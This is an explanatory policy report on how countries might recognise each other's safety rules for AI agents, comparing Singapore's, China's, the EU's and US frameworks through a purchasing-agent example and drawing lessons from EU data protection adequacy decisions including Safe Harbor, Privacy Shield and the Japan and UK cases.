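# Recognising AI agent safety rules across borders: what data protection shows

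## What does it mean for one country to accept another's safety rules for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans the steps of a task and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. If someone asks for the best price on ball bearings, a chatbot gives an answer, while an agent can search suppliers' catalogues, write to their sales desks, place an order and pay for it. Governments are writing safety rules for agents country by country, but a single task can run through several countries in a few minutes. Lawyers call it recognition when one country accepts another's rules or checks in place of its own.

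Published definitions of an AI agent differ in wording but agree on most of the substance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international body based in Beijing, defines an agent as a system that plans and executes multi-step tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment with relatively little human intervention. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) emphasises independent action towards complex goals under limited oversight. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates two terms that many people use interchangeably. Its explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system, while "agentic AI" usually means several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it over long periods. Singapore's government framework for agents,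 quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and lists common features instead. Because the vocabulary is loose, a country has to work out whether its own law would classify a system the same way before it can accept a foreign certificate for "an AI agent".

### One order, four countries

For example, a US company might build a purchasing agent that runs on servers in Singapore. The company is the agent's provider (the firm that builds an agent or the model inside it). A German manufacturer, the deployer (the firm that puts the agent to use), might tell it to keep the factory stocked with parts. The agent might then order from a supplier it finds in Japan.

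The German firm does not want the agent to spend money unchecked, so it caps the value of each order, logs everything the agent does, requires a purchasing manager to approve any order above the cap, and can cut off the agent's access to the payment system. These are safety controls, which are measures that limit, record, check or stop what an agent does.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to obey the law, lists factors that could determine whose law applies to a system's actions under established legal principles: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, and where the people its actions affect are. For the purchasing agent's order, these factors point to all four countries: the servers are in Singapore, the developer is in the United States, the deployer is in Germany and the affected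 party is in Japan. Each factor is only a possible basis for applying a country's law, and that country may have no rule that uses it.

The European claim is firmer because it is written into the law. The EU AI Act's *Article 2*, which sets the law's reach, covers deployers located in the EU, including the German manufacturer. It also covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it covers the US company if it supplies the agent there. A third clause covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use the system's output, so the manufacturer could not avoid the law by having an American subsidiary run the agent and send back the results. The article doesn't list companies that only supply servers. It covers affected persons only if they are located in the EU, so the Japanese supplier would have to rely on other law if the agent harmed it.

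The AI Act is also only one of the European laws that can apply to an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes scenarios in which the law that applies depends on what the agent does. A customer service agent that reads a query containing personal data, logs the conversation and sends a confirmation email comes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. An agent that repairs IT systems for an energy utility comes under network security law. The paper concludes that a provider must start by listing everything the agent does to the outside world, the data it handles, the other systems it uses and the people whose rights are at stake. For the purchasing agent, this list would include the names and email addresses of the Japanese sales staff it writes to.

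Exporters have always dealt with foreign law, but they know when a shipment will cross each border and can prepare the paperwork. The purchasing agent may choose a Japanese supplier an hour after the German firm sets the task, and nobody may have known beforehand that Japan would be involved. *Legal Alignment* therefore considers agents that would work out which law applies as they go, using location data, information about the user and contract terms. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to decide this.

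Responsibility for harm is just as unsettled. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free US model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Agents add a further party because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an agent working across company boundaries deals with counterparties whose systems, policies and legal arrangements the deployer does not control. The paper also cites a developer's warning to investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". The Japanese supplier might also use its own agent to take orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats agents that deal with other organisations, or with strangers on the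 open internet, as needing different governance from agents that stay within one firm.

### Four ways to respond to differing rules

Trade law distinguishes between home and host countries. Here, the home country is the one whose authority assessed the agent, and the host country is the one where the agent acts and acceptance is sought. "Host" does not refer to web hosting. If a US authority assesses the purchasing agent, the United States is the home country, and Germany and Japan are hosts. If a Singaporean authority assesses it instead, Singapore is the home country, even though the provider is American.

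A host country can repeat the whole assessment itself. Japan's authorities would set aside foreign assessors' findings and do their own checks from the beginning. This keeps control in Japan but is expensive for firms. OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* divides the cost of differing rules into three parts, all of which remain under this approach: finding out what each country requires, adapting the product, and proving conformity to each authority separately.

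The host country can also accept a foreign system unilaterally. Japan might decide that agents assessed in the United States are safe enough to operate in Japan, and ask for nothing in return. The OECD counts this as a form of regulatory co-operation even though only one government acts. American providers would gain easier entry to Japan, but Japanese providers would still have to go through the full American process.

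Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's assessments. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, define "recognition" as treating the other side's regulatory system as equivalent, compatible or at least acceptable, and "mutuality" as both sides handing over authority reciprocally and at the same time. In the more common and more modest version, each country keeps its own rules and lets approved foreign bodies test against them. An American laboratory would test the purchasing agent against Japanese requirements, and Japan would accept the report. That cuts the cost of proving conformity, but the provider still has to learn the Japanese rules and build to them. More rarely, countries accept each other's rules as well, so the provider can build to one set.

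The last response is harmonisation, or making the rules themselves the same, as the EU did for its own members with the GDPR. Harmonisation removes most of the cost of learning and adapting to foreign rules. It does not automatically remove the cost of proving compliance, since two countries with identical rules can each insist on their own test. The OECD notes that even where Canada and the United States had broadly aligned their rules, differing enforcement procedures still caused friction. Harmonisation also limits governments' freedom to set their own rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, international coordination constrains sovereignty, reduces room for regulatory experiments and can mean long negotiations. Having less room to experiment is a serious drawback when regulators are still learning about a technology.

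Governments can combine these responses. The OECD describes a continuum of complementary mechanisms, and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, presents a similar spectrum from New Zealand that runs from unilateral action to full harmonisation. The OECD's chemicals scheme combines two of them by having countries accept each other's safety test data and align their testing tools. The OECD estimates that this saves more than €309 million a year, but the figure covers both parts, so it doesn't show how much acceptance alone saves.

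A country can also accept some of a single agent's safety controls and check others itself. Japan might accept a foreign finding that the purchasing agent's log is complete and tamper-proof, but want to check for itself that the approval step works when the messages are in Japanese. A safety control is portable if a second country accepts it without repeating the whole assessment. In this example, only the log would be portable, though the approval step might become so later.

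### Compatible rules and compatible software

"Interoperability" has two meanings in this field. Technical interoperability lets software systems exchange messages and use what they receive. Regulatory interoperability means that different countries' rules work together, so that meeting one country's rules helps a firm meet another's. Bacchus, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability of Data Governance Regimes*, illustrate technical interoperability with XML, a common format for structured data. For regulatory interoperability they call for much more: a legal basis for transfers, rules for handling data, rights for individuals, oversight, and enforcement with redress.

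Sources disagree somewhat on how regulatory interoperability relates to harmonisation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and says in a footnote that it and harmonisation effectively lead to the same result, a simpler set of rules. *Interoperability of privacy and data protection frameworks* (Robinson, Kizawa and Ronchi, 2021) reports a general consensus among experts at an OECD meeting that interoperable rules need not be identical or harmonised. The second view is more useful here because recognition takes place where countries keep different rules but still accept one another's work, and if the two words meant the same thing, there would be no name for that middle ground.

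Technical interoperability can exist without legal interoperability. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the Japanese supplier's ordering system a digital certificate stating who operates the agent and what tests it has passed. The supplier's software reads every field without error, but the certificate may still have no legal effect in Japan. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of a Chinese system for verifying who stands behind an agent, describes this limit. An identity verified under China's institutions is not automatically valid under eIDAS, the EU's framework for electronic identity, just as a Chinese identity card is not valid as a travel document. The paper finds no mutual recognition agreement for agent identities and no mechanism that works independently of national systems.

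Shared reporting formats still help regulators. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for common technical protocols in AI governance, proposes a standard machine-readable label for AI systems, with comparable figures on matters such as bias and the origin of training data. It presents the label as a compliance credential that an AI system could use in other countries. With such a label, a foreign regulator would not have to translate between reporting formats, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the figures and whether they cover what its own law requires.

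### Four questions for any arrangement

Arrangements with similar names can work very differently. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. What is compared? It may be laws, firms or test results. Japan could ask whether American law protects people well enough, whether this provider runs its business responsibly, or whether this version of the purchasing agent passed a particular test. A good answer to one says little about the others: a careless firm can operate under a strict law.

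2. Who judges? A government department, a court and a private certifier have different incentives and different expertise. Nicolaidis and Shaffer observe that what counts as compatible is usually seriously contested, because somebody has to say which differences between two systems are acceptable. Private parties make such judgements as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, so the purchasing agent could satisfy every regulator and still be unable to pay.

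3. Who enforces after acceptance? If the agent begins placing fraudulent orders in Japan, the Japanese authorities may have the victims and the American authorities the power over the provider. Somebody has to pass on the complaint and somebody has to act on it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A host country that relies on the home country to sound the alarm may be relying on a channel that does not exist. Trust can fail in the other direction too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that a country with strong rule of law must refuse to help trace an agent's owner for a country without it, unless equivalent legal safeguards apply.

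4. What happens when the accepted thing changes? The provider may replace the underlying model, or the German firm may raise the spending cap or connect the agent to a new payment tool. Each change can undo the basis of an earlier assessment while the certificate stays the same. The law can change as well, in either country. An arrangement therefore needs some rule on which changes the provider must report, who looks at them, and whether acceptance continues in the meantime.

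Data protection is the first precedent to consider on these questions because governments have decades of experience applying national rules to data, which crosses borders easily. The OECD issued its privacy guidelines in 1980 and added provisions on interoperability in 2013. Robinson and colleagues report that 128 of 194 countries had privacy or data protection laws by April 2020. Governments have tried several ways of connecting those laws, from formal findings that a foreign system is good enough to voluntary certification of individual firms.

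## How do national rules for AI agents differ?

Singapore, China, the EU and the United States have each published something that bears on AI agents, but the documents are hard to compare because they differ in kind. Singapore has issued advice for companies, and three Chinese government bodies have issued a policy plan. The EU has a binding statute that covers agents without defining them, and the US federal government has a programme for developing technical standards. Most of the legal duties in this comparison therefore come from the EU, and those that matter most for agents do not start until December 2027.

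### Advice, policy, statute and standards

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance that recommends measures to organisations. Ignoring the guidance is not in itself illegal, though the same conduct may break another law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May, incorporating feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It focuses on agents built on generative AI models and leaves out older agents that follow fixed rules.

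In China, the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official definition of agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition includes memory, whereas IMDA treats it as something developers sometimes add. A simple system that keeps no memory between tasks is therefore clearly an agent in Singapore but arguably not in China.

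Sources disagree about whether the Opinions are legally binding. Some secondary accounts call them enforceable from 15 July 2026, but the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a newsletter article, suggests they are not. The ten items on safety and governance contain no start date or penalty, and many of them tell officials and industry to study, explore or encourage something. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the document "implementation guidelines". In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), a translated interview, an official of the internet regulator describes it as a way to carry out the government's 2025 policy on AI adoption, which aims for adoption of agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027.

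In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao groups the agent document with new rules on AI ethics and human-like AI and dates all three to July 2026, though that date may belong to a different document. On this evidence, the Opinions are a policy document, and a company faces penalties only where another Chinese law provides for them.

The Opinions still show where regulation is heading. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use filing requirements, testing and product recalls, in line with existing law. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting and industry self-regulation. The policy analysis *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on AI law, so new legislation may follow.

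The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, officials explain that an agent will usually count as an AI system and contain a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for both apply. The duties then depend on the use:

- Bans on harmful manipulation apply to every agent.
- Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that deal with people or generate content.
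- Agents in high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, will face the strictest requirements.
- Developers of the most powerful models must manage the risks of agentic use, and a model's autonomy and access to tools can help to put it in this group.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were running late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delay covers the articles on human oversight, logging and what deployers must do.

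Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent that a company releases in November 2027 and does not change could stay outside the rules for years, but replacing its underlying model might bring it under them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

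The term "Agentic AI" appears in a new annex to the Act, as an example of emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code records what an assessor is competent to assess and puts no duty on the makers of agents. Besides data protection and network security law, *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and the revised Product Liability Directive as sources of duties for those makers.

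In the United States, the standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, which places no obligations on companies. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, with American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols for agents; and research on agent security and identity. The agency wants people to trust agents enough to use them and agents to work with one another's systems. It also speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

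Some binding American rules come from the states. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its duties apply to those developers, so it reaches agents only through the models inside them.

| | Singapore | China | EU AI Act | US (NIST initiative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
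| Definition | Plans, decides and acts over several steps towards a user's goal | Autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution | None for agents; the general definition of an AI system applies | AI capable of autonomous actions (a description only) |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Policy document; penalties depend on other laws | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary |
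| Who bears the duty | Mainly the deployer | Often unstated; some items name regulators, developers or platforms | Provider and deployer | Nobody |
| Human approval | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | User keeps the final decision; some actions need the user's authorisation | High-risk: people can override and stop the system; two must confirm a biometric match | None |
| Agent identity | Unique and verifiable, with a link to whoever is accountable | Registration platforms and digital identities, at the exploratory stage | None for individual agents | Research and consultation |
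| Logs | Complete and protected from deletion; no fixed period | Traceable behaviour in key uses | High-risk: automatic, kept for at least six months | None |
| Incident reporting | Within the organisation | "Information reporting" for lower-risk uses, without detail | High-risk: deployer informs provider and authorities | None |

### Human approval and permission limits

IMDA recommends that organisations "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval", but leaves the choice of checkpoints to them. Its examples of irreversible actions are "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". Requiring approval for every such action would halt the purchasing agent from the earlier example before each email to a supplier, and IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It also suggests letting users set limits,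 such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The German manufacturer in the example has set such a limit.

The framework is unusually specific about how to check whether approval works in practice. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not reading the requests. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

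The Chinese Opinions divide decisions into three groups: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. Users keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions". The Opinions do not assign particular actions to the groups, so they leave open whether an agent may place orders, make payments or delete files without asking the user, a question Geopolitechs raises. It is also unclear how a user would exercise the final decision over a payment the agent has already made.

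By contrast, the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended European text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". For most systems, the article does not require anyone to approve actions beforehand, so an agent could act alone all day while a trained employee watched, ready to stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it, though this rule has its own exceptions for policing and border control.

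Permission limits control which tools and data an agent can use, while approval rules control when it must stop and ask. IMDA recommends giving an agent "only the minimum tools and data access needed" and preventing users from giving it more access than they have themselves. It prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot call a tool that the system has blocked.

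One of IMDA's case studies resembles the purchasing agent. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it does not allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them.

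The shorter Chinese wording on permissions requires those responsible to "ensure agents do not exceed the scope of user authorization". Article 14 has no equivalent sentence. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", from which a provider might infer that it should restrict an agent's tools.

### Identity, logs and incident reports

Singapore has the most developed advice on agent identity. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also recommends recording whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA admits that current systems handle this badly, for example when one agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to help it.

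China's plan is more ambitious but at an earlier stage. The Opinions call for exploring registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. NIST has asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity. The AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to be registered, but a register of systems does not show which copy of an agent sent a particular order.

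Logging rules differ mostly in detail. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems in the EU to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (Mishcon de Reya) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. IMDA sets no retention period, but it recommends making records of failures impossible to delete. It also advises firms to decide what they need logs for before choosing what to record, since agents produce far more log data than people can read. The Chinese Opinions suggest blockchain as one way to make an agent's behaviour traceable in key uses.

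Incident reporting is the weakest point of comparison because only the European text clearly identifies who outside the organisation should receive reports. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must inform the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. Under IMDA's framework in Singapore, reporting stays inside the organisation. The system stops the agent and alerts a supervisor, and users have a contact person for complaints. The Opinions mention "information reporting" for lower-risk uses but don't specify what a firm should report, to whom or how soon. If the purchasing agent went wrong at a company that fully followed Singapore's framework, no regulator would necessarily hear of it.

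### Three kinds of difference

Some of these differences are only in wording. Singapore, China and the EU all call for a record that lets someone reconstruct what an agent did. IMDA asks for "complete audit trails", the Opinions for "verifiable and traceable mechanisms", and Article 12 for the automatic recording of events. A provider could build one good log for all three, and a regulator could assess a foreign finding about that log despite the different terms.

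The Chinese and Singaporean limits on permissions, however, differ in substance, although a regulator comparing the two texts quickly could easily treat them as the same rule. Suppose the German manufacturer authorises its agent to use all of the company's bank accounts, although the agent needs only one. If the agent pays from a second account, it is still within "the scope of user authorization" and meets the Chinese wording. It fails Singapore's because the company gave it more access than the task required.

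Other differences are in thresholds, where two texts contain the same kind of duty but set it at different levels. For example, a company might use an agent with remote biometric identification to decide who may enter a building. Having one person approve each entry before the agent opens the door would fit IMDA's recommendation on high-stakes actions, but from December 2027 the EU will require two people to confirm the match. The company can meet both standards by following the stricter one, at some expense.

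Recognition is harder because a Singaporean finding that the approval step works would not cover the second approver, which a German authority would have to check itself.

No duty in the four sets of documents prevents a company from meeting another. This is only weak evidence that the rules are compatible, because a true conflict requires two binding duties, and most of these texts, including Singapore's framework, are not binding.

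Conflicts could still develop as more rules become binding. Other EU or national law can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs, but if a privacy law outside Europe required earlier deletion, a deployer could not obey both. Technical protocols could also conflict. The Opinions promote a Chinese standard for connecting agents, the Agent Interconnection Protocol, and support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. If China made its protocol compulsory in one of those sectors and another country required a different one for the same exchange, a provider could build two versions of its agent, but they might be unable to communicate with each other. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could split the market for agents, much as national controls have split the internet.

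### Which rules reach the purchasing agent

The AI Act covers both the German manufacturer and its American provider in the earlier example, but few of the Act's duties apply to ordering ball bearings. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview does not list buying parts as a high-risk use. The oversight and logging articles would therefore not cover the agent even after December 2027, and under this law the manufacturer could still choose whether to keep the spending cap, the approval step and the log.

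The American company could lose that exemption through its advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts, but they matter a great deal for agents because companies often sell agents as general assistants. Arthur Cox, a law firm, says the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole. Dividing a high-risk job among several agents that each look harmless would therefore probably not avoid the high-risk classification.

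The manufacturer can also change the agent's status. If it started using a purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the system would go from low-risk to high-risk, and the manufacturer could take on the provider's duties. An earlier finding that the agent was safe for buying parts would be of little use in judging whether it was safe for ranking applicants.

One European rule already in force requires providers to design agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards, explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction and that an agent which only talks to another machine needs no such notice. So the rule applies when the purchasing agent emails an order to a salesperson in Munich, but not when it sends the same order to the supplier's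 ordering agent.

Singapore's framework fits the purchasing agent best, but it imposes no duties, even though the servers are in Singapore. The manufacturer's cap, log, approval step and cut-off all match IMDA's advice. The main gaps would be a separate identity for the agent and regular checks on the manager who approves orders. The Chinese Opinions would become relevant if the manufacturer used the agent at a Chinese subsidiary. Routine office purchasing would probably be lightly regulated there, although regulators could treat a particular industry as sensitive. In the United States, the NIST initiative requires nothing of the provider, and California's law would matter only if the developer of the underlying model was large enough to be covered.

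None of these rules requires an authority to assess the purchasing agent before it places its first order, so a Japanese regulator willing to accept a foreign assessment would have no official one to accept. The closest thing in the documents is a private test that IMDA describes. Knovel Engineering, a Singaporean consultancy, used seven user accounts and four areas of company data to check whether a property developer's agent would reveal information to staff who had no right to see it. The Chinese Opinions promote "mutual recognition of certification and testing results" as part of building up testing services, but do not mention foreign certificates.

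## How do adequacy decisions work, and why have some been struck down?

Since 2000, the EU has been assessing how other countries protect personal data. If the European Commission finds a country's protection good enough, it issues an adequacy decision, and companies can then send personal data there freely. The Commission judges the country's law and how it works in practice, so companies there usually benefit without applying. American companies, however, have to sign up, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down the decision that covered them.

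Suppose the German manufacturer's agent from the earlier example sends the names of the company's buyers to the supplier in Japan, the provider in the United States and the servers in Singapore. Japan has an adequacy decision, so the manufacturer can send the names there much as it would send them to France. The American transfer is just as simple if the provider has joined the scheme that the US decision covers. Singapore has no adequacy decision, so the manufacturer needs another legal basis, usually a contract that uses official wording.

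### From proposal to repeal

Article 45 of the GDPR sets the rules for adequacy decisions on transfers of personal data. The Commission can approve a whole country, a territory, an international organisation or a single sector within a country, and it must state exactly what the decision covers.

The Commission examines much more than a country's privacy law. It looks at the rule of law, human rights, the rules for passing data on to another country, and whether people can enforce their rights before an authority or a court. It must also look at national security law and public authorities' access to personal data, the points on which the American decisions later failed. It considers whether the country has an independent supervisory authority with enough power to enforce the rules, and what international commitments the country has made.

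According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission first proposes a decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, then gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft before the Commission adopts it. The member states can block a decision but the EDPB cannot, although litigants can cite a critical EDPB opinion in later challenges. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision at any time, but only on the ground that the Commission exceeded its powers.

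Once a decision is in force, companies need no further authorisation or safeguard to send data from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein to the approved country. They still have to follow the rest of the GDPR, so a company that had no right to collect the data still has no right to send it. Only the UK has a decision that covers data that police forces exchange.

The Commission must monitor approved countries continuously and provide for a review at least every four years. If it finds that protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, with immediate effect in urgent cases if it chooses. Transfers already made remain lawful. The Commission must also open talks with the other country to fix the problem.

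Reviews have been slow. Eleven decisions predate the GDPR, and the Commission published its first review of them under the GDPR in January 2024, more than five years after the law took effect. It published its first report on South Korea in July 2026, over four and a half years after adopting the decision.

Few countries have an adequacy decision. In March 2024 the Commission counted 15 countries and territories with one. It added the European Patent Organisation in 2025 and Brazil in January 2026, bringing the total to at least 17. That is a small share of the 128 countries with privacy laws that Robinson and colleagues counted in 2020, even after excluding EU members from the 128.

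### "Essentially equivalent"

Article 45 requires "adequate" protection without saying how good it has to be. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The country can use different legal means as long as the protection people get matches in substance.

The GDPR gives people a general right, which American law lacks, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, cited this gap, among other arguments, when he challenged the current US adequacy decision before the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the argument failed because the GDPR still binds many of the companies that handle transferred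 data, and American laws on credit, housing, employment and insurance restrict automated decisions in the areas where they matter most. Some cases fall outside both sets of rules, but the judges thought them too few to make the overall protection inadequate.

The test tolerates some gaps, and lawyers disagree about how many. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, argues that the General Court was less demanding than the Court of Justice, and cites its preference for the phrase "substantially equivalent" as a sign of this. A reader replied under her article that the difference comes from translation. The French text of the 2015 ruling already had "substantiellement équivalente" where the English had "essentially equivalent". The reader seems to be right about the wording, but Allioui's second argument does not depend on it. She argues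 that the General Court relied mainly on a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, which gives states more leeway on national security, and set aside stricter rulings by the Court of Justice.

### Japan's extra rules and Britain's expiry date

A country that falls short may not have to rewrite its law. When the Commission examined Japan, it found that Japanese law gave special protection to some kinds of sensitive data, but not to data on sexual orientation or trade union membership. People also had no right to see or correct data that a company was going to delete within six months.

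Japan's privacy regulator closed these gaps with Supplementary Rules, which bind any business in Japan that receives personal data from the EU under the decision. They add the missing categories of sensitive data and give people rights over European data even if a company keeps it only briefly. They also limit onward transfers to other countries. A certificate under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme Japan belongs to, is not enough to allow such a transfer. The regulator and the Japanese courts can enforce the Supplementary Rules. The Commission attached them to its decision in January 2019, and Japan approved transfers to the EU on the same day.

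A drawback of this solution is that a Japanese company has to know which of its records came from Europe, since two customers in the same database could have different rights. Japan has since removed some of that difference by amending its general law, which dropped the six-month exemption for everyone from April 2022.

In 2021, British data protection law was still close to a copy of the EU's, but the Commission worried that Parliament, free to change the law after Brexit, might do so. It therefore gave its two UK adequacy decisions an expiry date, 27 June 2025, which no earlier adequacy decision had. As the date approached, Parliament was still working on a bill to amend the law, so the Commission extended the decisions by six months to examine the final text. In December 2025 it renewed them until December 2031.

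An adequacy decision with an expiry date lapses unless the Commission makes a fresh finding, whereas one without an expiry date stays in force even when its review is late, as the eleven old decisions did. The Commission moved the expiry date in the British case, but it had to consult the EDPB and the member states again to do so. The current US decision has no expiry date.

### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

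The Commission approved the first American arrangement, Safe Harbor, in July 2000. The United States had no general privacy law comparable to the EU's, so the decision covered only companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles. *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that ended the scheme, describes how a company joined. An officer signed a letter to the US Department of Commerce that set out the company's privacy policy, the body that would hear complaints and the government agency that could take action against it. The benefits began the day the company certified itself. If it broke its promises, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could pursue it for deceptive practices.

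Companies could depart from the principles as far as national security, the public interest or law enforcement required. If American law conflicted with the principles, they had to follow the law.

By September 2013, 3,246 companies had certified under Safe Harbor. Earlier that year Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed mass surveillance programmes run by the US government. The Commission looked into Safe Harbor and reported in November that many certified companies did not fully comply, and that every company involved in PRISM, one of those programmes, appeared to be certified. It concluded that the scheme could not continue as it was, but that revoking the decision would hurt certified companies on both sides of the Atlantic. It therefore left Safe Harbor in force and opened talks with the US authorities.

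By then Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had filed a complaint asking the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook Ireland from sending his data to the United States. He complained in Ireland because Facebook's European users had their contracts with its Irish subsidiary. The dispute reached the Court of Justice, which declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid on 6 October 2015 in the ruling now known as Schrems I.

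The main legal ground was narrower than readers might expect from the surveillance scandal. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission had never stated that the United States "in fact 'ensures'" adequate protection through its law or its international commitments. Article 45's predecessor required the Commission to assess a country, but it had assessed a set of promises by companies. The judges therefore did not need to examine whether the privacy principles were adequate.

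The Court identified two problems that a proper assessment would have to address. According to *CJEU, judgment of 6 October 2015, C-362/14, Schrems (Safe Harbor)*, a legal summary, the Court held that generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and that the lack of any legal remedy compromises the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

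The Court also found that the Commission had exceeded its powers by restricting national regulators. The Safe Harbor decision let them suspend transfers to a certified company only under tight conditions, such as an imminent risk of grave harm. *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that national regulators must instead be free to examine complaints about transfers, even to an approved country, but only the Court of Justice can declare the Commission's decision invalid. This gives anyone in the EU a possible route to the Court through a national regulator and a national judge.

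The replacement, Privacy Shield, arrived in 2016 with more detailed rules for companies and closer enforcement. It also created an ombudsperson in the US State Department to look into Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Schrems pursued his complaint, and on 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too, in Schrems II. This time the Commission had made the finding that was missing in 2015, but the judges held that it was wrong because American surveillance law allowed access to European data beyond what was necessary and proportionate. They also held that Europeans had no effective remedy, because the ombudsperson was not independent of the government and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

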